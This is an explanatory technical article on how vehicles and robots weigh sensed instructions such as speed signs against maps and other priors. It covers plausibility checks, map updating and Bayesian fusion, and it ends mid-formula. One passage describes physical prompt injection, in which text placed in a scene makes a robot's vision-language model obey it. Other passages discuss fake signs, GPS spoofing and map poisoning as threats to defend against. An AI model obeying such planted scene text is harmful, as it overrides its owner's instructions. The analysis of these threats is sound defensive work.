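# How robots and vehicles check sensed instructions against what they already know

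## What it means to check an instruction seen in the world

Robots and automated vehicles take many of their instructions from things around them, such as speed limit signs, traffic lights, cones, a police officer's raised hand, or a notice on a door. Checking such an instruction means comparing it with what the machine already knows, or with what its other sensors detect, before acting on it.

Suppose a car's stored map lists a limit of 50 km/h for a road, but its camera reads 30 on a sign. The local authority may have lowered the limit since the mapmaker last surveyed the road. The camera may have misread an 80. The sign may be on a nearby side street, or it may apply only to lorries or only during school hours. Slowing to 30 is right in some of these cases and wrong in others, but the camera's output is the same in all of them.

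A *directive* is an instruction that a machine perceives in the world. The machine's *prior* is the information it already had about the rule or the road. A *plausibility check* tests the directive against the prior or against other sensors.

### Where the check sits in a car and in a robot

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most automated driving software is still a chain of separate modules, although these modules increasingly use AI. *EvoEye* (2026) lists the usual modules: localization works out where the vehicle is, perception detects what is around it, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning computes a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Reading signs is part of perception, and the camera software that finds and classifies signs is called *traffic sign recognition*. Ordinary cars also use it in intelligent speed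 assistance, which displays the current speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it.

A *navigation map* is a road-level map used for route guidance, and it includes attributes such as speed limits. An *HD map* is made for automated driving and shows lanes, signs and signals at centimetre scale. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says HD maps make the vehicle more reliable because the onboard software has less to work out from its sensors alone.

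In a modular system, the speed limit of 30 read by the camera and the limit of 50 stored in the map are separate numbers, and an engineer can write a rule that compares them. Some newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning a single model turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Such a model may not contain these two numbers, and any weighing of the sign against prior knowledge then happens inside the trained network, where it is much harder to inspect.

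Robots increasingly rely on a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) lists describing scenes and recognising text among its uses, and notes that it typically cannot produce low-level movements. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that it often suggests waypoints, objects or steps instead, which a separate controller carries out. *VISOR* (2026) defines a vision-language-action model as one that adds a component to output the control signals directly. In both designs, the same network processes the owner's request and any writing visible in the room. The robot can therefore follow a note on a wall as if it were a command. Placing text in a scene to cause this is an attack called *physical prompt injection*.

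### What a machine can perceive and what it can know beforehand

In a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2025) defined a traffic control device broadly, as any sign, signal, marking or other device that uses colours, shapes, words, sounds or touch mainly to communicate a rule, a warning or guidance to road users. The signs and lights on a school bus count. An officer's hand does not seem to count, since it is not a device, so "directive" has to be a wider term.

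A machine can know much more about some directives in advance than about others. A permanent sign stays up for years, so a map can store it. A sign at roadworks may be gone in a week. A map can store a traffic light's position but not its current colour. Cones carry no text and mark out a path that contradicts the painted lanes. A gesture lasts a second or two, and its meaning depends on who makes it. Free text ("bridge closed, use the ford") has no fixed vocabulary, so no catalogue of known signs can contain it.

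*Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) distinguishes explicit speed limits, which are shown as a number on a sign, from conditional limits, which apply only at certain times or in certain weather or traffic. An *implicit limit* follows from the type of road or area, without a numbered sign. The usual examples are motorways, town entries and residential zones. The camera may detect a town sign that has no number on it, so the car has to supply the limit from its knowledge of that country's traffic law.

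Priors can therefore come from traffic law as well as the map. They can also come from physics, since signposts do not move and a cyclist does not travel at 150 km/h. The least explicit priors are those a network has learned from its training data about which signs appear on which roads.

### Three questions about one sign

Deciding what to do about the 30 sign involves three questions. Did the car read the sign correctly? Is the sign real, and meant for this car? Does this car have to obey it now? The car can get any one of these wrong even if it gets the other two right, so recognizing the sign correctly is not enough.

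Reading a sign correctly does not establish that it applies to the vehicle. *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page in a Kia owner's manual, lists among the causes of error a sign attached to another vehicle and a sign installed between the main road and an exit. The camera can read both correctly. An 80 on a lorry's tailgate, for example, is legible but does not apply to the car behind it. Kia also warns of cases where the reading itself fails, such as a misread minimum-speed sign or a number on some other sign taken for a limit. Better recognition software would fix those misreadings, but it would not tell the car that the lorry's 80 applies only to the lorry.

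A speed limit sign may be real and meant for every driver on the road, but if a plate below it restricts the limit to wet weather, the limit doesn't apply on a dry day. Cameras can also have trouble reading real signs. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, which covered tests by the British safety organisation Thatcham Research, reported that LED speed limit signs caused problems for a Tesla Model Y.

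A car can also display the correct speed limit because of a bad reading. Suppose the implicit limit in a town is 50 and the camera picks up a "50" from an advertisement. The driver must keep to 50, but the software has mistaken an advertisement for a speed limit, and the same mistake could produce a wrong limit if the next advertisement has a different number on it.

Test procedures have begun to reflect these distinctions. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), from the European body that awards safety ratings to new cars, scores speed limit displays on public roads over at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. One of its two accuracy scores counts events, including changes in the legal limit. The first sign for snow or for another vehicle category that the car correctly ignores also counts as an event, so a car can earn credit for not applying a sign it has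 read. If a limit depends on a condition that the car cannot evaluate, the car may show the ordinary limit and indicate that a conditional one exists.

### Plausibility and its three levels

Plausibility is a concept from fault detection, the part of engineering concerned with detecting sensor and software failures. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) defines it as trust in a hypothesis that comes from checking information against prior knowledge or other sources. The paper distinguishes plausibility from measurement uncertainty, which is the sensor's statistical inaccuracy, and from risk, which combines an event's likelihood with its impact. For example, sign recognition software can read "100" beside a British road with very little measurement uncertainty, but the reading has low plausibility because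 Britain has no 100 mph limit. The risk depends on whether the car only displays the number or also adjusts its speed to it.

*Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), from AUTOSAR, the partnership that standardises car software, describes a plausibility check as a condition on a program's variables that the software can test while running. Geissler and colleagues sort such checks into three levels, following earlier work by Versmold and Saeger.

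The simplest check compares a single reading with a set of acceptable values. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars in Thatcham's tests at times displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, none of which is a legal limit in the UK. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani argued that cars should filter out such readings, and a list of the country's legal limits would be enough to do this. Some of the low readings may have been accurate, though, since 5 mph notices are common in private car parks. The list would not help the car in the opening example, because 30 and 50 are both ordinary limits. The three cars displayed the wrong limit in roughly one in ten to one in four of the events Thatcham counted, and this filter can remove only the errors that fall outside the legal limits.

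**Checks on redundant sources.** The software compares two sources for the same quantity, such as the camera's speed limit of 30 and the map's 50. The Darmstadt master's thesis *Plausibilisierung von Umfeld Sensordaten in automatisierten Fahrzeugen* describes a scheme by Versmold and Saeger that gives a score of +1 for full agreement, 0 when the deviation reaches half the permitted maximum, and −1 when it exceeds the maximum. Allowing some deviation makes sense for two sensors that measure a speed or a distance, since they never agree exactly. But speed limits come in steps, so sensor noise can't explain the difference between 30 and 50.

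The method's weakness is that a disagreement does not show which source is wrong. Both AUTOSAR and the thesis make this point, and both use further evidence to settle it, such as a third source, so that two can outvote one, or an independent check on each value. The third source must not be prone to the same error. A second camera behind the same windscreen can expose a defect in the first, but both will read a fake sign the same way. The map is independent of the camera but describes the road at an earlier date, so the two can disagree even when both are working correctly.

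**Checks against a model.** The software can also predict what it should observe and compare that with what it does observe. One simple model is that road signs stand still. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres a second, so a signpost 100 metres ahead should be 75 metres ahead one second later. If a "sign" reading 80 is still 100 metres ahead, it is probably on the back of a lorry travelling at the same speed as the car. Checking the number against the list of legal limits would not catch this error, because 80 is a legal limit.

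An observation can fail a check and still be true. Geissler and colleagues treat any object under two metres long and wide as implausible if it moves faster than 20 metres a second. Their software then moves its belief from "exists" to "unknown" instead of treating the object as absent. The same restraint seems right for signs, since an odd sign may be real.

Fault detection only partly works for checking signs. AUTOSAR's guidance concentrates on random faults, such as a failing sensor, but a scene can be misleading even when every sensor works properly, and a forger can choose a believable number. A fake 30 sign on a road with a limit of 50 matches an entry on the list of legal limits, and it also passes the stationary-sign test if it is fixed firmly in the ground.

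### Obeying too much and obeying too little

A *false acceptance* is obeying a directive that was misread, fake, not in force or meant for someone else. A *false rejection* is ignoring or overriding a directive that was real and binding, and missing one altogether has the same effect. A car whose map gives a limit of 50 makes a false acceptance if it brakes for a 30 sign that belongs to a side street, and a false rejection if 30 is the new limit and it keeps to 50.

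The incident behind NHTSA's letter to Waymo looks like a false rejection. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A driverless Waymo car came from a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The letter does not establish whether the software failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and proceeded anyway. NHTSA asked Waymo how it detects stopped school buses and what part *remote assistance* plays. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for guidance but do not steer it.

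Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other because the evidence for real directives overlaps with the evidence for false ones. A faded, half-hidden genuine sign can look worse on camera than a crisp sign on the wrong road. Any threshold the designer sets for obeying a directive will therefore exclude some real directives and admit some false ones. Suppose the software must detect a sign in ten camera frames instead of five, at ten frames a second. It will accept fewer misreadings, but a vehicle at 90 km/h will travel another 12.5 metres in the extra half second, and a sign partly hidden by a passing van may never reach ten frames.

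Geissler and colleagues simulated twelve radars along about 600 metres of motorway and lowered the threshold at which one radar confirmed a tentative object. That radar began to report many objects that were not there, and the neighbouring radars could not confirm them. The checks in the Darmstadt thesis, by contrast, tolerate implausible readings for about 0.7 seconds, because healthy sensors also produce odd values now and then and the author wanted fewer false alarms. As a result, the software also keeps accepting readings from a failed sensor for about 0.7 seconds.

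Stricter checks can reject genuine instructions. *A Unified Approach towards Fault Detection of Vehicle Lateral Dynamics Sensors* observes that simple models need excessive exception handling to avoid false alarms. A model that rejected any speed limit too fast for the next bend would need such exceptions, because a limit is a maximum and many genuine limits are too fast for the bends they cover. AUTOSAR also warns about outdated checks left in production code, and a list of legal limits written before a country introduces a new one will reject the new signs.

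The trade-off holds only while the information stays the same. An independent source can reduce both errors at once, and a car in Britain can discard 100 mph readings without rejecting any genuine limit. Where the trade-off remains, the designer has to decide which error is worse, and the answer varies with the directive. On a street where the limit really is 30 km/h, false rejection is worse. Van der Laan and colleagues cite a European Transport Safety Council finding that a collision at 50 km/h is five times as likely to kill a pedestrian as one at 30. On a fast road, accepting a false 30 can cause harsh braking in front of following traffic if cruise control acts on the reading. False acceptances also matter in a car that only displays the limit. Al-Ani told Auto Express that wrong readings are the reason people turn the system off, and after that it no longer warns them about the real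 limits.

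## Where prior knowledge comes from and how it goes out of date

The stored limit of 50 in the opening example could have come from a survey vehicle, other drivers' cameras, a local authority's database or the traffic code. Each source goes out of date in a different way, so how much the vehicle should trust the number depends on where the number came from and how old it is.

### What the maps contain

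A navigation map divides the road network into segments and stores a speed limit for each one. *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, an early proposal by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues for combining such a map with a camera, describes an entry with two parts, the type of street and the limit. Either part can be "NONE" if nobody has recorded it.

An HD map attaches rules to individual lanes and records where signs are. Waymo's public dataset, for example, contains the speed limit of each lane, the position of each stop sign and the lanes it governs (Lambert and Hays, 2021, *Trust, but Verify*). With a map like this, the car can look for a particular sign in a particular place and detect that it is missing.

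HD maps take a lot of labour to make. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people annotating road geometry by hand to the centimetre and then validating the result. Map companies have traditionally collected signs and speed limits with their own survey vehicles, which have better sensors than ordinary cars but are few. Stenneth, Zaba and colleagues (2019) say this produces about one update per quarter in *Method, Apparatus, And System For Traffic Sign Learning*, a patent application from the map company HERE. If the authority changes a limit the day after the survey vehicle passes, the map can be wrong for three months, and for longer in a car that does not receive updates.

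Authorities can shorten this delay by publishing their own records. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that, under EU rules that took effect in January 2025, speed limit data must be accessible through national access points, and traffic information providers must use it once it reaches a minimum quality. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance, also requires that the version of any map data in the car be easy to verify. But the version number only shows when the company released the map, not when anyone last checked a given street.

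Some directives change too quickly for any of this. Bahlmann and colleagues list roadworks and electronic signs with variable limits among the cases where a map fails, along with rural roads that nobody has annotated. Kia warns drivers about new roads and roads under construction. Lambert and Hays would leave temporary closures, cones and barriers to the car's own sensors. (The recall filings on robotaxis that entered closed lanes do not blame the maps.)

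### Limits that no sign shows

TomTom estimates in *Speed Limit Maps Improve mandatory Intelligent Speed Assistance and vehicle safety ratings* that about 60% of speed limits in Europe are implicit, meaning that no numbered sign shows them. The estimate comes from the company's internal data, and TomTom sells the maps that supply these limits. Even if the true share is much lower, a car that relied only on numbered signs would have no limit to show on many roads.

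To derive an implicit limit, the software has to establish the country, then the kind of road, then the vehicle's category and sometimes the weather or the season. These rules vary widely, as shown in the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Default speed limits*, a table that volunteers compile from traffic laws. A French motorway has a limit of 130 km/h, or 110 in the wet. In a Spanish town the limit is 30 on an ordinary street but 50 where there are at least two lanes in each direction. Lithuania lowers its motorway limit from 130 to 110 between November and March. Lorries often have separate defaults. HERE's *Get ahead with ISA* notes that many German motorways have no limit for cars, while lorries have a general limit of 80 km/h that may not be signposted.

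The same camera image can correspond to different speed limits in different countries. A road without a centre line has a default limit of 30 km/h in Japan and 40 km/h in China (30 if it is in a town). Often there is no sign to photograph, because authorities typically do not signpost limits set by national or regional rules, according to GeoConnexion's *HERE launches Intelligent Speed Assistance Map for automakers*.

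A car can assume the wrong speed limit if it ignores regional differences in default limits. Where defaults differ by region, the European Commission's regulation lets a manufacturer use the value that is more common across the country. In Belgium, the urban default is 50 km/h in Flanders and Wallonia but 30 km/h in Brussels. A car using the more common value would assume 50 km/h on an unsigned street in Brussels and still comply with the regulation on this point.

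The type of road is uncertain too. *maxspeed:type vs source:maxspeed // StreetComplete* (Zwick, 2018) points out that legal categories such as "residence district" do not match the road classes in a map. One response is to grade the certainty of the inferred limit. The software library *osm-legal-default-speeds* (westnordost) returns 40 km/h for a Bolivian road tagged "residential" but marks the match as fuzzy, because such roads are often, but not always, urban. A plausibility check could use that grade, since a sign that contradicts a fuzzy default is much less surprising than one that contradicts a surveyed limit.

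Default speed limits go out of date all at once when a legislature changes the law, so OpenStreetMap contributors usually leave them out of the map. Ramm (2022) explained in *Set speed limit in a country* that if contributors entered a default on every road, they would have to update all the roads after a new law, and nobody could tell a signed limit of 100 from an assumed one. The OpenStreetMap Wiki does describe tags that record whether a limit comes from a sign or from the law. It also advises contributors to record that a Latvian road is dirt, which anyone can verify, and to let software work out the default limit of 80.

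Only about 12% of roads in OpenStreetMap had a speed limit entered, according to *Inferring default speed limits* (Zwick, 2022), so software has to fill in the rest from a table, which can contain mistakes. GIScience's *Country-specific Speeds*, part of the documentation for a route planner, gives 80 km/h for cars on Czech motorways. The OpenStreetMap Wiki gives 80 km/h for urban motorways and 130 km/h for rural ones, so the route planner's table seems to apply the urban figure everywhere. This only makes the route planner's arrival times wrong, but a car that checked signs against the table would treat every genuine 130 sign as suspicious.

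### From a passing car's camera to a map entry

Ordinary cars pass a new sign long before the next survey vehicle does, and many of them can already recognize signs. HERE's patent application describes a system that turns these sightings into map entries, and *High Precision Map Conflation of Fleet Sourced Traffic Signs*, by Kango, Eraqi and Moustafa, describes Amazon's system for its transport fleet, which does the same. The measurements here are Amazon's, because the patent application describes a design and not its performance.

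In HERE's design, when a car detects a sign, it reports the sign's type and value, the side of the road, the time, and the car's own position and heading. The reported position is usually the car's, and the sign may be some way ahead. Amazon's software estimates the sign's position by comparing several images taken as the vehicle moves, a technique called structure from motion.

The next step groups reports that probably concern the same sign. With HERE's example settings, the system processes reports every 24 hours and requires at least three within 15 metres of each other, with the same or similar properties, so one car's misreading is not enough to form a group. But a fixed distance works badly at junctions, where signs facing different roads can stand a few metres apart. Amazon's software also compares the direction each sign faces, the angle of view and the vehicle's heading, and it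 varies the permitted distance with the confidence of the sightings. In two test regions, this raised the average precision of the clusters from 75% to 90% for traffic lights and from 96.5% to 98.5% for stop signs.

The software must then decide which road the sign governs. HERE gives the example of a 40 mph sign between a main road and a parallel side road. The sign applies only to the side road, but cars on both roads report it, so both roads get a cluster. Amazon uses a hidden Markov model to find the sequence of roads that best explains a vehicle's whole series of position readings. Kango and colleagues added the compass heading, so that a road becomes less likely if it is far from the GPS point or runs in a different direction from the car. On 886 difficult cases, the share matched to the correct road rose from 26% to 84%.

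Amazon's software discards signs that are already in the map and scores the rest. The scoring model combines many small decision trees, and its inputs include the confidence of the detection, GPS accuracy, the number and spread of sightings, and the complexity of the junction. Signs that score above a threshold go straight into the map, and people review the others.

Kango and colleagues report in their abstract an average precision of 99.55% on this fast path, which could add 51% of stop signs and 21% of traffic lights. Their detailed results differ slightly, giving 99.28% precision for stop signs, 99.55% for traffic lights, and a 20.1% share of traffic lights added. An entry counted as correct only if its type, position and other attributes were all right. Fewer than one in a hundred automatic entries was wrong, but about half the stop signs and four-fifths of the traffic lights still needed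 a person. These figures do not cover speed limits, where the system must also read a number.

In Shanghai, Hu, Wu and colleagues used cheaper equipment, an Android phone app, to record 15 drives totalling 80 km, and compared the recordings with an HD map containing 91 signs (*Incremental Crowd-Source Data Fusion and Map Update Method Based on Driving Data*, 2025). For each detected sign, the software looked for mapped signs within 30 metres. It scored each candidate by multiplying the confidence of the classification, the visibility of the sign from the car's direction, the similarity of type and a factor for position error. The similarity was 1 for an identical sign and 0.6 for the same kind of sign with a different number. A "30" detected beside a mapped "50" could therefore still match, and the software would treat it as an old sign with a new value.

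The raw sign positions were off by 7.50 metres on average. Merging sightings from several drives reduced the error to 5.66 metres. Finally, if nearby signs already in the map all appeared shifted in one direction, the software shifted the new sign back by the same amount, which reduced the mean error to 3.69 metres. A lane is roughly three and a half metres wide, so the corrected position is often on the right road but not reliably over the right lane.

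Hu and colleagues also deleted signs from the map to simulate new ones. The method found 58% of them with 88% precision, so about one in eight of the signs it added was wrong. Amazon's higher threshold lets through far fewer errors but leaves more real signs waiting for review. The trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection arises in building the map as well as in the car, and an error in the map affects every car that uses it.

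Removed signs are harder to detect than new ones because the only evidence is a lack of sightings, which a van parked in front of the sign would also cause. Hu and colleagues list removal as one of five possible outcomes but report no results for it. HERE's simplest rule uses a speed limit learned from recent sightings if there is one, and the stored limit otherwise. This suits roadworks, where the old limit usually comes back, but after a sign is permanently removed, the rule restores a limit that no longer exists.

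### Does the road still match the map?

Map change detection software compares the live scene with the stored map and estimates whether they still match. Lambert and Hays built the first public dataset of real changes for this task, with 1,043 short drives in six North American cities, more than 200 of which contained a change to lane markings or pedestrian crossings. Real changes were too scarce for training, so Lambert and Hays made artificial ones by editing correct maps, for example by deleting a crossing or changing a line's colour.

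They also measured how often streets change by dividing each city into 30-by-30-metre squares and counting those where lanes or crossings changed within five months. About 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. The count omits signs and temporary works, so the share of streets where some directive changed must be higher.

Lambert and Hays's best model received the front camera's image, a drawing of the map from the same viewpoint, and labels marking road and paint in the image. It was right on 67% of changed scenes and 78% of unchanged ones, an average of 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average was 84% on artificial changes, so testing only on edited maps would have overstated its accuracy. They considered the model well short of what a vehicle would need.

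Map changes are so rare that a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the real changes it catches. Lambert and Hays estimate the chance of encountering a changed map square at any given moment at about 5.5 in 100,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 22% of unchanged scenes would raise roughly 6,000 false alarms for every real change it caught. An alarm can therefore be a reason for other vehicles to look more closely, but not a reason to discard the map.

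Progress on this dataset has been slow. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at Alibaba's delivery business, looks for each element of the stored map in the camera images and treats those with low confidence as outdated. On added and deleted crossings, it recognised 48.9% of the changed cases, against 40.0% for the earlier method, but accuracy on unchanged cases fell from 68.2% to 66.0%. The average of the two rose from 54.1% to 57.4%. (The 72% above comes from a different selection of scenes.) Repeated visits helped more with the related task of drawing the map, where the score for map quality on straight roads rose from 45.6% on the second pass to 57.6% on the third.

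More recent work tries to separate real changes from measurement error. *LoDA* (2026) compares laser surveys of Subiaco in Australia from 2023 and 2025. It estimates the smallest change that the data can reveal at each spot, given the roughness of the surface, the density of measurements and the uncertainty in the vehicle's position. Robots have the same problem indoors. *FOCUS* (2026) simulates a robot that repeatedly inspects a warehouse containing boxes, shelves, forklifts and signs. For each object the robot tracks

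L = log (belief that the object has changed ÷ belief that it has not)

and edits its map once L passes a threshold. The threshold comes from runs in which nothing changed: the designer records the highest L that each object reached by chance and sets the threshold high enough to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. After the threshold is crossed, the software rules out "unchanged" for good, so a mistaken alarm deletes a correct entry.

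A map still needs repair after a change is detected. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for repairing outdated city maps, notes that noisy or coarse change detections make the repair harder. Some developers avoid old maps and have the car draw one as it drives. This map is always current, but it comes from the same sensors that read the signs, so it cannot serve as an independent check on those readings.

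### False positions and corrupted maps

A correct map gives the wrong speed limit if the car looks up the wrong place. An attacker can cause this without changing the map or any sign, by transmitting counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing). In 2019 the security company Regulus Cyber reported doing so to a Tesla Model 3 that was following a route on a motorway with driver assistance switched on. By its account, the car acted as if its exit were just ahead, slowed sharply and left the main road miles too early. Regulus sells protection against spoofing, so it had an interest in a dramatic result.

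Vandals can also edit the map. In August 2018, New York City appeared under an antisemitic name in Snapchat and other apps that used maps from the company Mapbox. The name came from a malicious edit to OpenStreetMap, one of Mapbox's sources. Mapbox said its software had flagged the edit, but a human reviewer had let it through by mistake. Sending doubtful entries to a person, as Amazon does, therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A reviewer would also find an altered speed limit much harder to spot than an offensive city name.

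An attacker can poison a map by sending misleading reports to the service that builds it. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 phones through quiet streets in Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The phones affected live traffic information, not a stored speed limit, but sign maps built from fleet reports have a similar weakness. With HERE's example settings, three reports are enough to form a cluster, and one person could send all three if the service does not verify where reports come from.

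Someone who puts up a convincing fake sign may not need to fake any reports, because every passing car will report the sign. If it stays up for a day, its speed limit could enter the map, and under HERE's simplest rule it would replace the surveyed limit. The next car's camera reading would then match its map. HERE's design and the Shanghai method both store fleet findings in a separate layer, so as a safeguard the car could also compare the sign with the older surveyed limit.

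## Combining a sign reading with a map

When a car's map gives a speed limit of 50 but the car reads 30 on a sign, either source could be wrong. How much weight to give the sign reading depends on how often each source is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Bayes' rule turns those error rates into a probability for every possible limit. Dempster–Shafer evidence theory is similar, but it allows some of the belief based on a source to remain not assigned to any particular limit. Researchers built prototype speed limit assistants using both methods between 2008 and 2011.

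### Bayes' rule for a speed limit

Let L be the true limit, m the map entry and r the camera's reading. Bayes' rule is then

P(L | r, m) = P(r | L) × P(L | m) ÷ P(r | m)

P(L | m) is the prior, the probability of limit L given only the map. P(r | L) is the probability that the camera would produce reading r if the true limit were L. The divisor is the sum of P(r | L) P(L | m) over all possible limits, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

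The formula assumes that, for a given true limit, the camera's reading is independent of the map entry. Bahlmann and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a map entry does not change what a sign looks like. The assumption can fail on a neglected road, where neglect has left both the map out of date and the signs dirty.

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose the map lists 50, and the prior is 0.95 for 50, 0.04 for 30 and 0.01 for 80. The camera reads a limit correctly with probability 0.95. It mistakes 50 for 30 with probability 0.02 and 50 for 80 with the same probability. It mistakes 30 for 80, or 80 for 30, with probability 0.01. If it reads 30, the calculation is:

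| True limit | Prior from the map | Chance of reading 30 | Product | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0190 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0380 | 67% |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.2% |

One reading has raised the probability that the limit is 30 from 4% to about 67%. The prior favoured 50 over 30 by about 24 to 1, but the camera is 47.5 times as likely to read 30 when the limit is 30 as when it is 50, so the odds are now about 2 to 1 in favour of 30.

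If the camera reads 80 instead, the products are 0.0190 for 50, 0.0095 for 80 and 0.0004 for 30, so 80 is only about 33% likely. The camera is as accurate as before, but the prior for 80 is a quarter of the prior for 30.

With a newer map, based on a survey last week, the prior might be 0.986 for 50, 0.004 for 30 and 0.01 for 80. A reading of 30 would then make 30 only about 16% likely. The figure for 80 stays at 0.01 because it could represent the chance that the car has matched itself to the wrong road, which a newer map would not prevent. The drawback of such a strong prior is that if the council put up a real 30 sign yesterday, the car would still judge 50 much more likely. Whether it should slow down anyway is a separate question, because wrongly staying at 50 and wrongly slowing to 30 do different amounts of harm.

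Real cameras of the period misread fewer signs than the one in this example but missed more. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) reports that software for American and European speed limit signs correctly detected about 90% of them, missed about 10% and misclassified about 1%. If that 1% splits evenly between the two wrong values, the camera reads 30 on a 50 road with probability 0.005. With the older map, the limit is then about 88% likely to be 30 when the camera reads 30. So a camera's readings can be more reliable even if it misses more signs.

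The camera's miss rate matters when it detects no sign. Suppose the car has passed the place where a new 30 sign would have to stand, and the camera detected nothing. If the camera misses one sign in ten, the probability that the limit is 30 falls from 4% to about 0.4%. Some probability remains because a lorry may have hidden the sign.

These rates also cover only how accurately the car reads signs, and a sign it reads correctly may not apply to it. Suppose 3% of streets with a limit of 50 have a clearly visible 30 sign that belongs to a side street. The chance of reading 30 on a 50 road then rises from 0.02 to about 0.05, and the 67% in the table drops to 44%. A manufacturer that takes its error rates from a test set of cropped sign photographs would miss this effect, and its cars would give too much weight to signs.

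### Repeated frames of one sign

A camera photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches, so the readings are not independent. Applying Bayes' rule to every frame as if they were can overstate the probability that the limit matches the reading. With the fresher map, one reading of 30 gives a 16% probability that the limit is 30. A second reading, treated as independent, raises it to 90%, and a third raises it to 99.8%. At ten frames a second, that rise takes a fifth of a second.

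The calculation is wrong because errors in different frames have the same causes. Mud on the digits or a low sun behind the sign is still there in the next frame, so the same network will probably misread the sign in the same way.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares three simple ways of combining the error probabilities of successive frames. Multiplying them assumes that the errors are independent. Taking the lowest avoids that assumption but tends to select the frames where the software was overconfident. Taking the highest is cautious, but a single blurred frame can then give an otherwise good series a high error probability. For three frames with error probabilities of 10%, 20% and 10%, these methods give 0.2%, 10% and 20%.

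Their own method estimates the error from data instead. The software stores the readings of one sign and clears them when its tracker moves to another. It computes the share of frames that agree with the combined answer, the number of frames, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the frames that agree. A model trained on these features and on image quality estimates how likely the combined answer is to be wrong.

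To build and test it, Groß and colleagues took 1,307 image series from a German benchmark, each showing a car's approach to one sign in 29 or 30 images. They added rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects in realistic combinations based on historical weather data and street locations. Most defects stayed the same throughout a series, so errors were linked from one image to the next, as they would be on the road. Combining the images made the readings more accurate, and the extra features improved the estimates of uncertainty.

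Many systems use a simple counting rule. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes roadwork software that accepts a temporary speed limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames, with at least 80% of the readings in agreement. For electronic message boards, which may rotate between several messages, the software collects text from many frames and looks for "Speed Limit" or "MPH" next to a number.

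If misreadings were independent, with a 2% chance in each frame, the chance of getting the same wrong number in 12 out of 15 frames would be about two in a billion billion. Any wrong limit that passes the rule in practice therefore almost certainly has a lasting cause, such as dirt, a sticker or a sign meant for someone else, and checking more frames of the same sign will not reveal the error.

### Adding the possibility of tampering

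Measured error rates are averages over ordinary dirt, weather and viewing angles, for signs that nobody has tampered with. They don't cover signs altered to fool the camera. An attacker who wants a car to read 30 where the limit is 50 can try many alterations and put up the one that works. A camera that misreads ordinary 50 signs 2% of the time may misread this one 95% of the time.

The formula can allow for this by splitting the camera's behaviour into two cases. Let t be the probability that someone has tampered with the sign:

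P(r | L) = (1 − t) × P(r | L, genuine sign) + t × P(r | L, tampered sign)

As an illustration, suppose that on roads with a limit of 50, one sign in a hundred is a fake or altered sign that the camera reads as 30 with probability 0.95. For simplicity, ignore tampering on the other roads. The chance of reading 30 where the limit is 50 becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.029. With the older map, a reading of 30 now means a real limit of 30 with probability 58%, an honest misreading with probability 29% and a fake with probability 14%. (The figures are rounded.)

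Tampering also limits what the camera can establish alone. Even if the frames were independent and the car collected hundreds of them, they would rule out only accidental misreadings, because a fake 30 sign looks like a 30 sign in every frame. The probability of a real 30 limit could not rise above 81% with the older map, or above 29% with the fresher one. To raise it further, the car needs evidence that differs between a real new limit and a fake one.

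Choosing t is difficult. Tampering may be very rare on average but common at the few signs an attacker selects. Setting t high to be safe makes the car doubt genuine signs too. At t = 0.05, a real limit of 30 is only 38% likely after the reading of 30, even with the older map, and the car would reject many new limits it should obey.

### Leaving part of the belief uncommitted

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possibility, even when there are no good grounds for choosing one. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster introduced in 1967 and Glenn Shafer formalised in 1976, relaxes this requirement. It starts from a list of possible speed limits, exactly one of which is true. Each source spreads a total *belief mass* of 1 over sets of these limits. Mass on {50} supports 50 alone, while mass on {5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50} supports a low urban limit without favouring any of the six. Mass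 on the whole list represents the share that the source leaves as "unknown".

Nienhüser's 2014 doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Kontextsensitive Erkennung und Interpretation fahrrelevanter statischer Verkehrselemente*, explains the result as a range rather than a single probability. The lower end, called belief, is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside the hypothesis. The upper end, called plausibility, is the total mass on all sets that overlap it. If a map assigns 0.7 to a speed limit of 50 and 0.3 to "unknown", then 50 has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, while 30 has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3.

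Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one with every mass from the other. Each product goes to the overlap of the two sets. If the sets do not overlap, the product counts as conflict. For any set A that is not empty:

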